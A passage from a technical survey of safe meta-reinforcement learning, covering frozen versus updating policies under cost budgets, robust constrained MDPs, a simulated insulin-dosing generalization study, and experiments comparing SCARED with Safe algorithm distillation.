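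$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} \big[\, r_k\,(11 - k) + l_k\,(10 - k) \,\big],$$

since a lucky first try already earns 1 and an unlucky one doesn't.

Under the per-episode constraint, $10\,l_k \le 1$ in task A and $10\,r_k \le 1$ in task B. The first try can therefore fall in any given episode with probability at most 0.2, and the best plan spreads it over the first five. With both sides equally likely, a first try in episode $k$ leads to a mean return of $10.5 - k$, which gives

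$$0.2 \times (9.5 + 8.5 + 7.5 + 6.5 + 5.5) = 7.5 .$$

To carry this out, the robot tries a side with probability 1/5 in episode 1. As long as it hasn't yet tried one, it does so with probability 1/4 in episode 2, 1/3 in episode 3, 1/2 in episode 4 and 1 in episode 5.

Under the average constraint, the robot can choose a side by coin flip in episode 1. It picks the costly side half the time, so its expected total cost is 5 and its expected return is $(10 + 9)/2 = 9.5$. The average cost per episode is $5/K$, which is within a budget of 1 only if $K \ge 5$. With ten episodes, the robot could even skip the coin flip and always go right first. This would cost 10 in task B, exactly the budget for the run, and earn 10 in task A but only 9 in task B. No policy can guarantee more than 9.5 in both tasks, because the mean of the two returns is at most 9.5.

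| Policy | Return in either task | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the task | 10 | 0 |
| Memoryless, budget holds in both tasks | 1 | 10 |
| With context, per-episode constraint | 7.5 | 5 |
| With context, average constraint | 9.5 | 5 |

The two policies with context have the same expected total cost. As in the earlier search example, the per-episode constraint only delays the try, which lowers the return by two units here.

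The general form of this problem is a *multiple-environment Markov decision process*, which has one set of states, one set of actions and several possible transition rules. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) looks for a single strategy that reaches a required probability of success in each environment without being given the environment's identity. Such a strategy may need both memory and random choices, as it does here.

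### Not knowing the task and not being able to update

The figures of 7.5 and 9.5 apply to learning agents too. An agent that updates its parameters after every episode has also seen only zeros before its first try, so until then it must behave the same way in both tasks. The loss comes from not knowing the task, so freezing the policy doesn't add to it.

Freezing can add a second loss, which depends on what the network was trained on. Suppose a developer trains a network only on task A, where it learns to go right in every episode. Deployed in task B, it incurs a cost of 10 per episode, ten times the budget, and may continue to do so for the whole run. The costs appear in its context, but going right was always the best choice in training, whatever the context contained, so the network was never trained to respond to a cost.

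A learning agent with the same starting policy also incurs a cost of 10 in episode 1. If it then switches sides, its average cost over ten episodes is exactly 1 and its total reward is 9. If it needs three episodes at that cost before it switches, the average is 3. Updating therefore gives the agent a way to stop incurring costs, but doesn't guarantee that it stays within the budget. Freezing the policy is harmful when the training tasks don't cover the new task. A frozen network trained on both tasks can switch just as quickly as a learning agent, because it has learned that a cost on the right means it should switch sides.

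Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared frozen and updated networks on tasks outside the training range. Two of their agents, RL² and VariBAD, normally adapt only by using their own history as input. A score of 1 means an agent did as well as one trained from scratch on the test task, and 0 means it did no better than an untrained network. When a simulated agent had to reach goals in a direction it hadn't trained for, the frozen RL² scored −0.49 and the frozen VariBAD −0.20. When the researchers updated all the parameters on the test task, the scores rose to 0.52 and 0.91.

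Updating didn't help when the agents gathered no useful experience. In a version of the task that gave reward only near the goal, an agent called MAML, which always adapts by gradient steps, scored 0.00. It explored only in the direction of its training goals, so it never received a reward to learn from. The loss from ignorance can therefore occur even in an agent whose parameters are free to change.

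The comparison somewhat favours updating, because the updated agents had far more experience of the test task than the frozen ones. It also measured only reward. An agent with a cost limit could recover its return in the same way while incurring many times the allowed cost.

### Limited context and irreversible harm

Even a well-trained network loses what drops out of its context. In the two-task example this does no harm, because every successful episode confirms which side is right. Avoiding an obstacle, by contrast, produces no fresh evidence that the obstacle is there. Suppose the context holds the last $m$ episodes, and a robot tries a shortcut whenever its context contains no record of it. The shortcut costs $c$. The robot pays once, stays away for $m$ episodes, forgets and pays again, so its long-run average cost is

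$$\frac{c}{m + 1} .$$

With $c = 10$ and a budget of 1, the context must hold at least nine episodes. With only four, the average would be 2.

*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* gives a case with two environments where a strategy with infinite memory is more likely to succeed in both than any strategy with finite memory. If a run has a planned end, a long enough context removes this problem. The problem arises earlier in distillation. Moeini and colleagues had to thin out the recorded learning histories to fit them into their distilled network's context, so the training data may not show how an agent responded to a particular costly episode.

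More memory doesn't help a robot that can't recover from its first mistake. Suppose choosing the wrong side in the two-task example destroys the robot, at the same cost of 10. The coin flip still has an expected total cost of 5. That averages 0.5 per episode over the ten planned episodes, because the episodes a destroyed robot never runs count as zero cost, so the coin flip still meets the average constraint. But it destroys the robot half the time, and its expected return falls to 5.

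*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) describes a strategy in which the agent takes one informative action many times and counts the outcomes to identify its environment. It then returns to its starting state and switches to the strategy that suits that environment. The proof requires that the agent can return with probability 1, so it does not apply when a mistake can be fatal.

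For such tasks, *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) measures safety by the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state, instead of limiting expected cost. Li, Tang and Azizan argue that an agent can satisfy a limit on the mean and still violate safety in particular states. The probability of staying safe depends on the agent's physical state $x$ and on its belief $b$, the probability it assigns to each possible task given what it has observed. For example, with two possible tasks, a robot that has identified task A can go right at a junction with no risk, while a robot at the same junction that considers both tasks equally likely has a 50% chance of harm.

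If the user requires a 95% chance of avoiding destruction in both tasks, the robot can try each side with probability at most 0.05 over the whole run. Its expected return is then at most $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$. Neither context nor parameter updates can raise this limit, because the robot has to take the risk before it learns anything.

The method by Li and colleagues adapts without gradient updates, so it suits frozen networks, but it measures safety as an average over the agent's belief. If 99% of training tasks are like A, going right at the start counts as 99% safe, even though it is certain to cause harm in task B. The exact equations also assume that the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. In practice, a neural network approximates the belief, and the equations don't account for its errors.

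### Guarantees for tasks like those in training

Moeini and colleagues prove a theorem about the training scheme for their safe in-context policy. If training reaches a point where the policy and the Lagrange multiplier both stop changing, the policy meets the per-episode constraint and has the highest return the constraint allows. The theorem assumes exact optimisation and a zero duality gap. It does not relate training tasks to deployment tasks, so a network could meet the constraint on every training grid and violate it on a new one.

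*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) connects the training tasks to the test task through its assumptions. It assumes that the test task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. During training, a simulator returns the outcome of any action in any state, and exceeding the budget does no harm. The paper also assumes that at least one memoryless policy stays below the budget by a margin $\xi$ in every task of the family, which is a Slater condition for all tasks at once.

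In the two-task example, waiting satisfies the condition with $\xi = 1$. On the dark grid, standing still would satisfy it, if the robot can do so. But suppose the robot must move at every step, and all 24 cells within three moves of the start contain obstacles. It then incurs a cost of at least 3 if it leaves this area, and at least 15 if it stays inside for all 30 steps. No policy can stay within a budget of 2 on every layout in a family that includes this one.

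Training produces a library of policies. The developer samples many tasks and keeps a smaller set such that nearly every sampled task lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a task in the set. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference between their rewards, costs, starting distributions or transition probabilities. For each task in the set, the developer computes a nearly optimal policy and records its expected return and cost. The developer also computes one policy $\pi_s$ that is safe on every task in the set.

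At test time the robot starts with the safe policy and works through the library:

1. It selects the candidate with the highest recorded return.
2. In each episode it follows the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_s$ otherwise. At first $\alpha$ is zero.
3. It compares its average return and cost with the values that the training records predict for this mixture. If they differ by more than chance and the approximation error can explain, it discards the candidate, resets $\alpha$ to zero and selects the next one.
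4. If they agree for long enough, it raises $\alpha$, which approaches 1 at an exponential rate.

When $\varepsilon$ is very small, the first positive value of $\alpha$ is close to

$$\frac{\xi}{\xi + 2/(1-\gamma)} ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\xi$ stands for the margin of $\pi_s$ on the test task. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a margin of 1, the candidate runs in about 5% of episodes. The safe policy pays for the experiment, as it does in the S-OPS algorithm for a single task.

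No step changes the parameters of any policy in the library. Only the choice of candidate and the weight $\alpha$ change, and a fixed rule determines both from the history. The whole system is therefore a frozen policy with context as defined at the start, much like the distilled policy with an adjustable multiplier. This shows that a frozen policy can have a provable cost guarantee on an unseen task.

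With high probability, every mixture the robot runs has an expected discounted cost within the budget, so the guarantee corresponds to the per-episode constraint. The expectation averages over the random draw between the two policies, so the cost may be far higher in an episode where the robot draws an unsuitable candidate. The small probability of failure also includes the chance that the test task is far from everything in the library.

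To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, the method needs a number of test samples of order

$$\frac{\mathcal{C}}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^5} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The *covering number* $\mathcal{C}$ is the smallest number of tasks whose neighbourhoods contain nearly all of the distribution, here with neighbourhoods of radius $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$. The best comparable result without training that Ni and Kamgarpour cite has $S^2A/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $\mathcal{C}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Training helps if the tasks are so alike that a short library covers them.

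This is plausible for a family whose members differ only in how slippery the floor is, but it fails badly for the dark grid. Any two layouts differ by a whole unit of cost or reward in at least one cell, so no layout is close to another. There are 80 positions for the goal and about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to place 25 obstacles in the remaining 79 cells. If all layouts are equally likely, the covering number is about $2 \times 10^{22}$, compared with $S^2A = 26{,}244$. The theorem treats each layout as a separate case to memorise and makes no use of regularities that a neural network might learn, such as that the moves work the same way on every grid.

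Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching *lower bound*. For some distributions of tasks, every algorithm needs this many samples, up to logarithmic factors, to return a policy that is both nearly optimal and within budget. The bound holds even if the algorithm can try any action in any state of the test task. In these cases, halving the margin $\xi$ at least quadruples the data required. An algorithm that needs fewer samples may still exist for easier families of tasks, and Ni and Kamgarpour suggest looking for one that exploits the structure of those families.

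A short deployment run earns little return under this guarantee. The procedure needs at least $32 \ln(4K/\beta)$ episodes before it first increases $\alpha$, however wide the margin, where $\beta$ is a small number that sets the probability of failure. For $K = 50$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this is about 390 episodes, so the robot would follow the safe policy for its entire run. In the two-task example, this is equivalent to waiting for all ten episodes and earning nothing, although a policy designed for that example can earn 7.5 under the per-episode constraint.

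Training also starts with a very large sample of tasks, about 48 million when $\beta = 0.001$ and the covering number is 100. With these values, the theorem holds with probability of about 93%. The library must also be very fine, with $\varepsilon$ below about 0.00065 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\xi = 1$. These constants come from a worst-case proof. A developer could try looser ones, but the theorem would then no longer apply.

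Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid where tasks differed only in how noisy the robot's movements were. They could find the safe policy by solving the noisiest task, because a policy that stays within budget there also does so at every lower noise level. On ten test tasks, the method stayed within budget and lost about half as much return during learning as the best of three safe alternatives. This supports the claim for a family of tasks described by one number, with a known worst member. They leave test tasks from a different distribution to future work.

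### Safe updates on a new task

Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, prove what they call *anytime safety* for an agent that does change its policy at test time. Training looks for a starting policy that is within budget in every task and that improves as much as possible after one adaptation step. On a new task, the step has a closed form:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left( f_\phi(s,a) + \frac{A_r(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta} \right).$$

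Here $f_\phi$ contains the starting policy's scores for each action, and $\eta$ limits the size of the change. The *advantages* $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the extra return and extra cost of an action compared with the starting policy's average choice, and $u$ is a Lagrange multiplier for the new task. With suitable settings, each new policy is within budget and has at least as high a return as the starting policy.

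If the starting policy strictly meets the budget in every task, so does every adapted policy. The guarantee on return then compares the agent with the best policy under a tighter budget. If the developer instead lets the starting policy exceed the budget by a set amount, the guarantee compares the agent with the true optimum. However, the adapted policies may then also exceed the budget, by an amount that depends on the task distribution and grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

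The formula needs the advantages on the new task, which an agent in an unfamiliar task does not know. In the two-task example, the advantage of going right is positive in task A and zero in task B, where the cost differs instead, and the robot has to try a side to find out which task it is in. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that Xu and Zhu's guarantee assumes the test task is known. The guarantee therefore makes updates safe but does not address the agent's ignorance of the task. A frozen network, by contrast, may collect enough evidence about the task but have no learned way to act on it.

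Khattar, Ding and Sel (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a weaker guarantee for agents that adapt by gradient steps. They bound the average violation across tasks, and the bound tightens as the tasks become more alike. However, low costs in some tasks can offset high costs in others. If nine tasks in ten are like A and one is like B, a robot that always goes right exactly meets the cost limit on average, but incurs a cost of 10 per episode in every task like B.

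### One policy for every model in a set

A developer can also avoid the need to identify the task by choosing one policy that is safe in all the tasks that might occur. In a *robust CMDP*, the user states a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible models and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} J_r^M(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{M \in \mathcal{U}} J_c^M(\pi) \le \delta ,$$

where $J_r^M$ and $J_c^M$ are the expected return and cost in model $M$. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this goal and gives an algorithm that adjusts a policy and a price on cost together and converges to a policy within the budget.

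If the solution is memoryless, freezing it loses nothing. It satisfies both the average and the per-episode constraint in every model of the set, from the first episode onwards and without any test data. In the two-task example, the memoryless solution tries each side with probability 0.1. Its return is 1, compared with 10 for a robot that knows the task.

Most of this loss comes from the lack of memory. The policies with context are also limited by the worst case over tasks A and B, yet they guarantee 7.5 or 9.5. A developer who accepts the average constraint and trains a network to use its context could therefore keep nearly all the return. But the robust guarantee would then depend on the network responding correctly to every history it might receive, which is much harder to verify than two fixed probabilities.

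The return that can be guaranteed also depends on how the user chooses the set. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) describes a common choice, the *rectangular* set, in which the transition probabilities for each state and action vary independently of the others. This simplifies the mathematics but adds models that may never occur. If the costs of left and right vary independently in the two-task example, the set also contains a task where left and right both cost 10. The constraint becomes $10\,(p_L + p_R) \le 1$, and the return that a memoryless policy can guarantee in tasks A and B falls from 1 to 0.5.

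*Trading Safety Versus Performance* (2015), a study of robot swarms, limits this pessimism with an uncertainty budget $\Gamma$, which caps the total deviation of all costs from their expected values. Suppose the developer expects both sides to cost nothing but allows each to cost up to 10. With $\Gamma = 10$, in the worst case the whole deviation falls on the likelier side, so each side can again have a probability of 0.1. With $\Gamma = 20$, both sides can cost 10 at once, which halves the return. A robust linear programme finds the best policy for a given $\Gamma$, which is memoryless and randomised, as in the example.

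A set that is too wide can rule out even policies that seemed safe. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also studies a *contamination* set, where with some fixed probability the next state can be any state. In the worst case, 10% contamination on the dark grid moves the robot onto an obstacle in one step out of ten on average. A robot that tries to stand still for 30 steps then has an expected cost of at least 3, which exceeds a budget of 2.

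If the set is too narrow, the real task may lie outside it, and the guarantee then no longer limits the cost. Tests suggest that robust training still helps somewhat in this case. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that robust methods did better than standard ones on average across 273 kinds of disturbance, though both did much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. A developer who wants the formal guarantee has to know in advance that the set contains the task the robot will meet.

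## How well does a budget learned in training hold on new tasks?

A developer often has neither a proof that covers the new task nor a set of models certain to contain it. The remaining option is to train a policy under a cost limit, freeze it and measure how it behaves on tasks excluded from training. Insulin dosing suits this test because patients respond a little differently to the same dose.

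### One patient in training, nine others in the test

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. The policy observes glucose measurements, the insulin still active in the body and recent meals, but not how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly the gut absorbs sugar. Each patient is therefore a separate CMDP with the same actions but different transitions.

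The study covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each for children, adolescents and adults. For each of these nine groups, the researchers used each of eight safe learning algorithms to train a policy on one patient. They then froze each policy and ran it on nine other patients. They measured *time in range*, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a *risk index* that rises when glucose is dangerously low or high.

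| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
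| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The study's safety requirements are a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patient, but none met either requirement on unseen patients.

The seven algorithms enforce the cost limit in different ways. For example, PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO penalize cost with an adjustable weight, while CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. Yet all seven lost between 8 and 13 percentage points and ended within four points of each other, so choosing a different one would have made little difference. PCPO lost nothing because it had learned so little, so a small gap between training and test is not by itself evidence of safety.

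Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, and a policy trained on many might have lost less performance. The test episodes also lasted seven simulated days, compared with one in training, so the longer episodes may account for part of the loss. The table reports clinical outcomes, which show that patients were worse off but not how far the expected episode cost exceeded its limit.

### What a shield recovered

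The researchers then added a shield that checks the frozen policy's recommendations before they reach the patient. The shield's prediction model has learned several patterns of glucose change, and it uses least squares on the patient's recent record to set the weight of each pattern. The shield then predicts glucose over the next two hours for each of the policy's most likely doses, combined with every possible meal, and lowers the probability of combinations predicted to take glucose too low or too high. The lower threshold is 80 mg/dL, ten above the clinical limit, to leave room for prediction errors. If glucose falls below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and forces the patient to take carbohydrates.

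The shielded system is still a frozen policy, but it now uses context. It can infer a patient's metabolism from the record, an ability that training on only one patient did not require.

Time in range rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. The largest gains were 14.2 points for PPO-Lag and 13.5 for CPO, both in type 2 patients with a pump. Averaged over the three types, PPO-Lag gained 8.9 points and CPO 7.8. By comparison, they lost 10.1 and 10.6 points when they moved from the training patient to unseen ones.

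The shield was less successful elsewhere. In type 2 patients without a pump, it raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 4.5 points, but glucose fluctuated more than before, as it did with RCPO and TRPO-Lag. PCPO's time in range stayed below 46% in every group, because the shield mostly reweights actions that the policy already proposes and can do little if none of them are good. A simpler shield with fixed thresholds sometimes did better for such weak policies. For the others, it was often worse than no shield, because it responded to high glucose with large doses, overshot, and then recommended meals to bring glucose back up.

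Kwon and colleagues tested all of this in simulation, and they warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the shield's predictions.

### One price for fifty episodes

Each diabetes policy was trained on only one patient. Moeini and colleagues instead train a network across many tasks, so it must infer the current task from its context. They call their method SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual).

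In each round of training, the program draws a task and a budget at random and runs the policy for a whole series of episodes, 50 on the dark grid and 20 elsewhere. The policy receives its remaining budget as an input. On the grid, the training budgets range from 1 to 15. A network that always trained with the same starting budget would get few examples of how cautious to be with a small one.

The per-episode constraint imposes $K$ separate limits, and the textbook approach gives each its own Lagrange multiplier:

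$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau_k)] - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\, g_k(\pi), \qquad g_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta .$$

Here $g_k$ is the expected excess in episode $k$, which is negative if the episode is within budget. This version requires the developer to fix the number of episodes before training. If some training runs are shorter, the later multipliers also get fewer updates, which makes training unstable. SCARED therefore uses a single multiplier $\lambda$ for all episodes.

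Simply putting the same $\lambda$ in front of every $g_k$ changes the problem. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(\pi) = \lambda K \left( \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta \right),$$

which is the penalty for the *average* constraint. Cheap episodes can now offset expensive ones. Every unit of cost also reduces the objective by $\lambda$, even in an episode that is well within its budget. With separate multipliers this doesn't happen, because at the optimum $\lambda_k$ is zero for any episode that has budget to spare.

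Take two episodes with a budget of 2. In the first, the policy can choose any expected cost up to 10 and earns a return of 3 per unit of cost. In the second, the cost can't exceed 1 and each unit earns a return of 1. The best policy within both limits incurs costs of 2 and 1, for a total return of 7. With one plain multiplier, the objective is

$$(3 - \lambda)\,c_1 + (1 - \lambda)\,c_2$$

plus a constant, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two costs. Any $\lambda$ below 3 drives $c_1$ up to 10. But a $\lambda$ of 3 or more makes $c_2$ zero, so the second episode gives up a return it could have earned well within its budget.

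SCARED removes this effect by penalising only the excess:

$$L_\Sigma(\pi, \lambda) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau_k)] - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} [g_k(\pi)]_+ , \qquad [x]_+ = \max(x, 0).$$

In the example, any $\lambda$ above 3 now gives costs of exactly 2 and 1. The first episode gains nothing from exceeding its limit, and the second incurs no penalty. In optimisation theory, this is called an *exact penalty* because a finite $\lambda$ is enough to enforce the limit exactly. Peng and colleagues used the same method against harmful answers from language models.

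After each policy update, the multiplier follows the worst episode:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \big[\lambda + \eta \max_k g_k(\pi)\big]_+ .$$

In the earlier run of ten episodes, expected costs fall from 8 to 0.1 and the budget is 2. The average of 1.85 is within budget, so a plain multiplier would fall. SCARED's multiplier instead rises by $6\eta$, because the worst episode is 6 over budget.

### What the theorem covers

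Moeini and colleagues prove that a policy solves the stated problem if it is part of a *fixed point*, a pair of policy and multiplier $\lambda$ that the two updates leave unchanged. At a fixed point, the worst episode can't be over budget, since a positive excess would raise $\lambda$. All the penalties are therefore zero. Any other policy within the budget also has a penalty of zero, so if one had a higher return, the policy update would have chosen it.

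The proof needs the assumption of a zero duality gap only for the converse, that an optimal policy is a fixed point at some finite price. That price must be at least the largest of the optimal separate multipliers, which is 3 in the example. Moeini and colleagues do not prove that training reaches a fixed point.

The program is stricter than the stated constraint because it uses realised costs. Over a batch of recorded runs, it adds up how far the worst episode of each run was over or under budget. In the one-step example, a risky action costs 10, a safe one costs nothing and the budget is 3. The multiplier then stops changing only if the worst cost averages 3, which means that 30% of runs contain at least one risky episode. With 50 episodes per run, this allows a probability of about 0.7% of taking the risky action in each episode, while the stated constraint would allow 30%. This margin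 may help on new tasks.

The same sum makes training more lenient in another way, because each batch mixes tasks. Layouts whose worst episode has a low cost can offset a layout whose worst episode goes far over budget. Training still penalises the episodes that went over budget, but the weight of that penalty depends on the whole batch.

The theorem doesn't link the training tasks to the test task, so we have to measure whether the policy stays within budget on a new task.

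### Five environments and a shift from centre to edge

The work on safe in-context reinforcement learning uses five test environments.

| Environment | What the robot does | What it can't sense | What incurs cost | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | moves across a grid to a goal | goal and obstacles | stepping onto an obstacle | layouts |
| Point | steers a simple robot to a goal | goal and obstacles | touching an obstacle | layouts |
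| Car | drives a car-like robot to a goal | goal and obstacles | touching an obstacle | layouts |
| HalfCheetah | runs on two legs | speed limit | exceeding the limit | speed limits |
| Ant | runs on four legs | speed limit | exceeding the limit | speed limits |

Point and Car are continuous versions of the dark grid. In the two velocity tasks, the test limits are new but fall within the training range, so a network can succeed by interpolating between limits it was trained on.

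Moeini and colleagues wanted a harder test than this for the other three. Earlier studies of in-context learning had held out some goals from a map and trained on the rest. A held-out goal then usually had training goals on every side, and the network could again interpolate. In the new test, goals and obstacles lie mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in deployment. If $d$ is the distance of a cell from the centre, the two distributions are

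$$P_{\text{train}} \propto e^{-\alpha d}, \qquad P_{\text{test}} \propto e^{\alpha d}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5 .$$

On the 9-by-9 grid, a cell next to the start has about ten times the weight of a corner cell in training, and the ratio is reversed in the test. The training and test distributions would stop overlapping, with a total variation distance of 1, only if $\alpha$ grew without limit. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every test layout could in principle have occurred in training, though rarely.

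The shift also isn't equally hard for return and cost. The robot starts at the centre, where there are now fewer obstacles than in training, so its first steps are safer. But the goal is farther away and surrounded by more obstacles.

### SCARED against imitation and gradient updates

Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with three other methods. Safe algorithm distillation (*Safe AD*) is a frozen network that imitates the recorded training histories of a safe learning algorithm. MAML with a cost penalty adapts by gradient steps. SafeMeta is Xu and Zhu's method of safe updates.

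SCARED's return rose and its episode cost fell during a run in all five environments, and it did better than the other three methods. Safe AD came closest on the grid, where its return and cost also improved, but more slowly. In the navigation tasks, Safe AD's return improved but its cost did not fall. On Ant, both got worse.

MAML with a penalty didn't achieve both safety and a good return in any environment. SafeMeta earned higher returns than MAML in the velocity tasks, but its violations didn't fall even though it updated its parameters throughout. This is consistent with the limits of SafeMeta's theorem, which assumes the advantages are known, while an agent on an unfamiliar task has to estimate them.

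Moeini and colleagues conclude that parameter updates alone are not enough to control cost during exploration. Their results support this for the two methods they tested, but neither can take earlier episodes as input. The comparison therefore can't show how an agent would do if it both updated its parameters and kept a record of earlier episodes.

Context length similarly complicates the comparison with Safe AD. SCARED reads the last 1,500 steps, which cover a complete run on the grid. Safe AD reads only the last 100 there, a little over three full episodes, so its context no longer includes obstacles it hit before then. Moeini and colleagues chose a short context because Safe AD did worse with longer ones, whereas SCARED did better. They attribute this to how hard it is to learn which early actions led to later results from a fixed set of recordings. Extra experience doesn't explain SCARED's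 lead on the grid, where it trained on about 1 million steps and Safe AD needed about 4 million, including the steps used to collect its data.

### Does the policy respond to its budget?

A policy could keep its cost low on every task by acting too cautiously. To rule this out, Moeini and colleagues ran each method with 100 different budgets, from 1 to 10 on the grid, 10 to 50 in the navigation tasks and 0 to 5 in the velocity tasks.

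With SCARED, a larger budget raised the total return in every environment. The highest episode cost of a run also rose with the budget but mostly stayed below it. The same frozen parameters therefore produced cautious or bold exploration depending on the budget. MAML and SafeMeta behaved much the same whatever the budget. Safe AD was erratic, and on the grid its return fell as the budget grew. Safe AD also takes a target return as input, and Moeini and colleagues raised this target together with the budget, so unrealistic targets may have caused some of the erratic behavior.

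In the grid and navigation tasks, the training budgets covered the whole range of the test budgets, so the experiment tested new layouts only with budgets inside the training range.

The remaining budget affects SCARED only as an input to a frozen network, so the policy may still give some probability to an action whose likely future cost exceeds that budget. The shield that Kwon and colleagues built on top of the policy checks for such actions.

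### What Safe AD learns depends on its teacher

Safe AD can only imitate what its recordings contain. The original recordings came from PPO-Lag, one of the algorithms in the diabetes study. On the grid, Moeini and colleagues ran PPO-Lag with cost limits of 0, 2.5 and 5. In the other four environments they used only a limit of 0 and relied on its early, high-cost attempts for variety. They then gave the network budgets of up to 50 in the navigation tasks, although no recording came from a learner trained with such a budget. The data may therefore explain the network's poor response to budgets.

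In their work on algorithm distillation, Kwon and colleagues tested this by replacing the learning algorithm with a hand-designed teacher. The teacher gets only the information the network will get. It searches until it receives its first reward or, in the velocity tasks, its first cost, which shows that it has passed the speed limit. From then on, an expert policy makes the best use of what the search found.

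How boldly the teacher searches depends on the remaining budget $B$. On the grid, it tries a new move with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9\,\min\!\left(\frac{B}{15},\, 1\right)$$

and otherwise waits, though never more than twice in a row. With 15 units left it always tries something new, and with 3 left it does so 28% of the time. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it knows the goal, it takes the shortest known path without obstacles.

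The researchers made two sets of recordings of this teacher, one always with the largest budget and one with a budget drawn at random for each run. To see how varied the recordings were, they divided the possible combinations of future return and remaining budget into a grid of 400 cells. The recordings with a fixed budget reached 179 cells, and those with varied budgets reached all 400.

They then trained Safe AD on each set and tested it on new tasks with random budgets. The final return below is the mean return over the last three episodes. In Point and Car, this is the share of those episodes that reach the goal. This study uses a larger grid, with 13 by 13 cells and 50 obstacles.

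| Environment | Final return, fixed budget | Final return, varied budgets | Mean episode cost, fixed budget | Mean episode cost, varied budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark grid | 0.73 | 0.89 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Point | about 0.1 | 0.17 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Car | 0.24 | 0.49 | 13.2 | 14.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 170 | 207 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Ant | 312 | 351 | 4.5 | 5.6 |

Training with varied starting budgets raised the return in all five environments but lowered the cost in only two. Part of the benefit may arise simply because the test includes smaller starting budgets, which, as Kwon and colleagues point out, are new to a network trained only with the largest one.

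The mean cost also doesn't show how often the policy exceeds its budget. On the grid, test budgets average 8 and the mean cost is 3.9, but 23% of episodes exceed their budget. On Ant, budgets average 7.5 and the mean cost is 5.6, but 36% of episodes go over. An operator who sets a small budget benefits little when another operator leaves part of a large budget unused.

### A safe teacher and a less safe student

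Another experiment varied the quality of the expert that takes over after the search. The stronger expert earned about twice the return of the weaker one and went over budget less often. A network that learned only from the stronger expert would presumably be safer as well.

| Environment | Strong teacher's episodes over budget, training tasks | Safe AD's episodes over budget, test tasks |
|---|---|---|
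| Dark grid | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Point | 11.5% | 14.0% |
| Car | 12.7% | 24.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 12.3% | 29.8% |
| Ant | 7.3% | 48.0% |

In every environment, the network went over budget more often than the teacher it had imitated, and on Ant it did so more than six times as often. Kwon and colleagues didn't run the teacher on the test tasks, so the difference may come partly from harder tasks and partly from imperfect imitation. But a low violation rate in the training data doesn't carry over to the frozen policy.

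Return can also improve while compliance with the budget gets worse. On HalfCheetah, when the strong expert supplied 75% of the recordings, Safe AD earned a return of 304 and went over budget in 10.5% of episodes. When the strong expert supplied all of them, the return rose to 463 and the violation rate nearly tripled. A plausible reason is that the network learned to run faster but learned less precisely where the limit was.

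The new recordings seem to repair some of Safe AD's earlier failures. The version trained on PPO-Lag's histories had negative returns on HalfCheetah and Ant and reached the goal in only about 5% of Car episodes, compared with 49% for the new one. It also incurred far less cost on Car and none on HalfCheetah. Kwon and colleagues caution against attributing the whole difference to the teacher, because the older version trained on only 8 tasks per environment, the new one trained on between 64 and 309, and the two were tested on different tasks.

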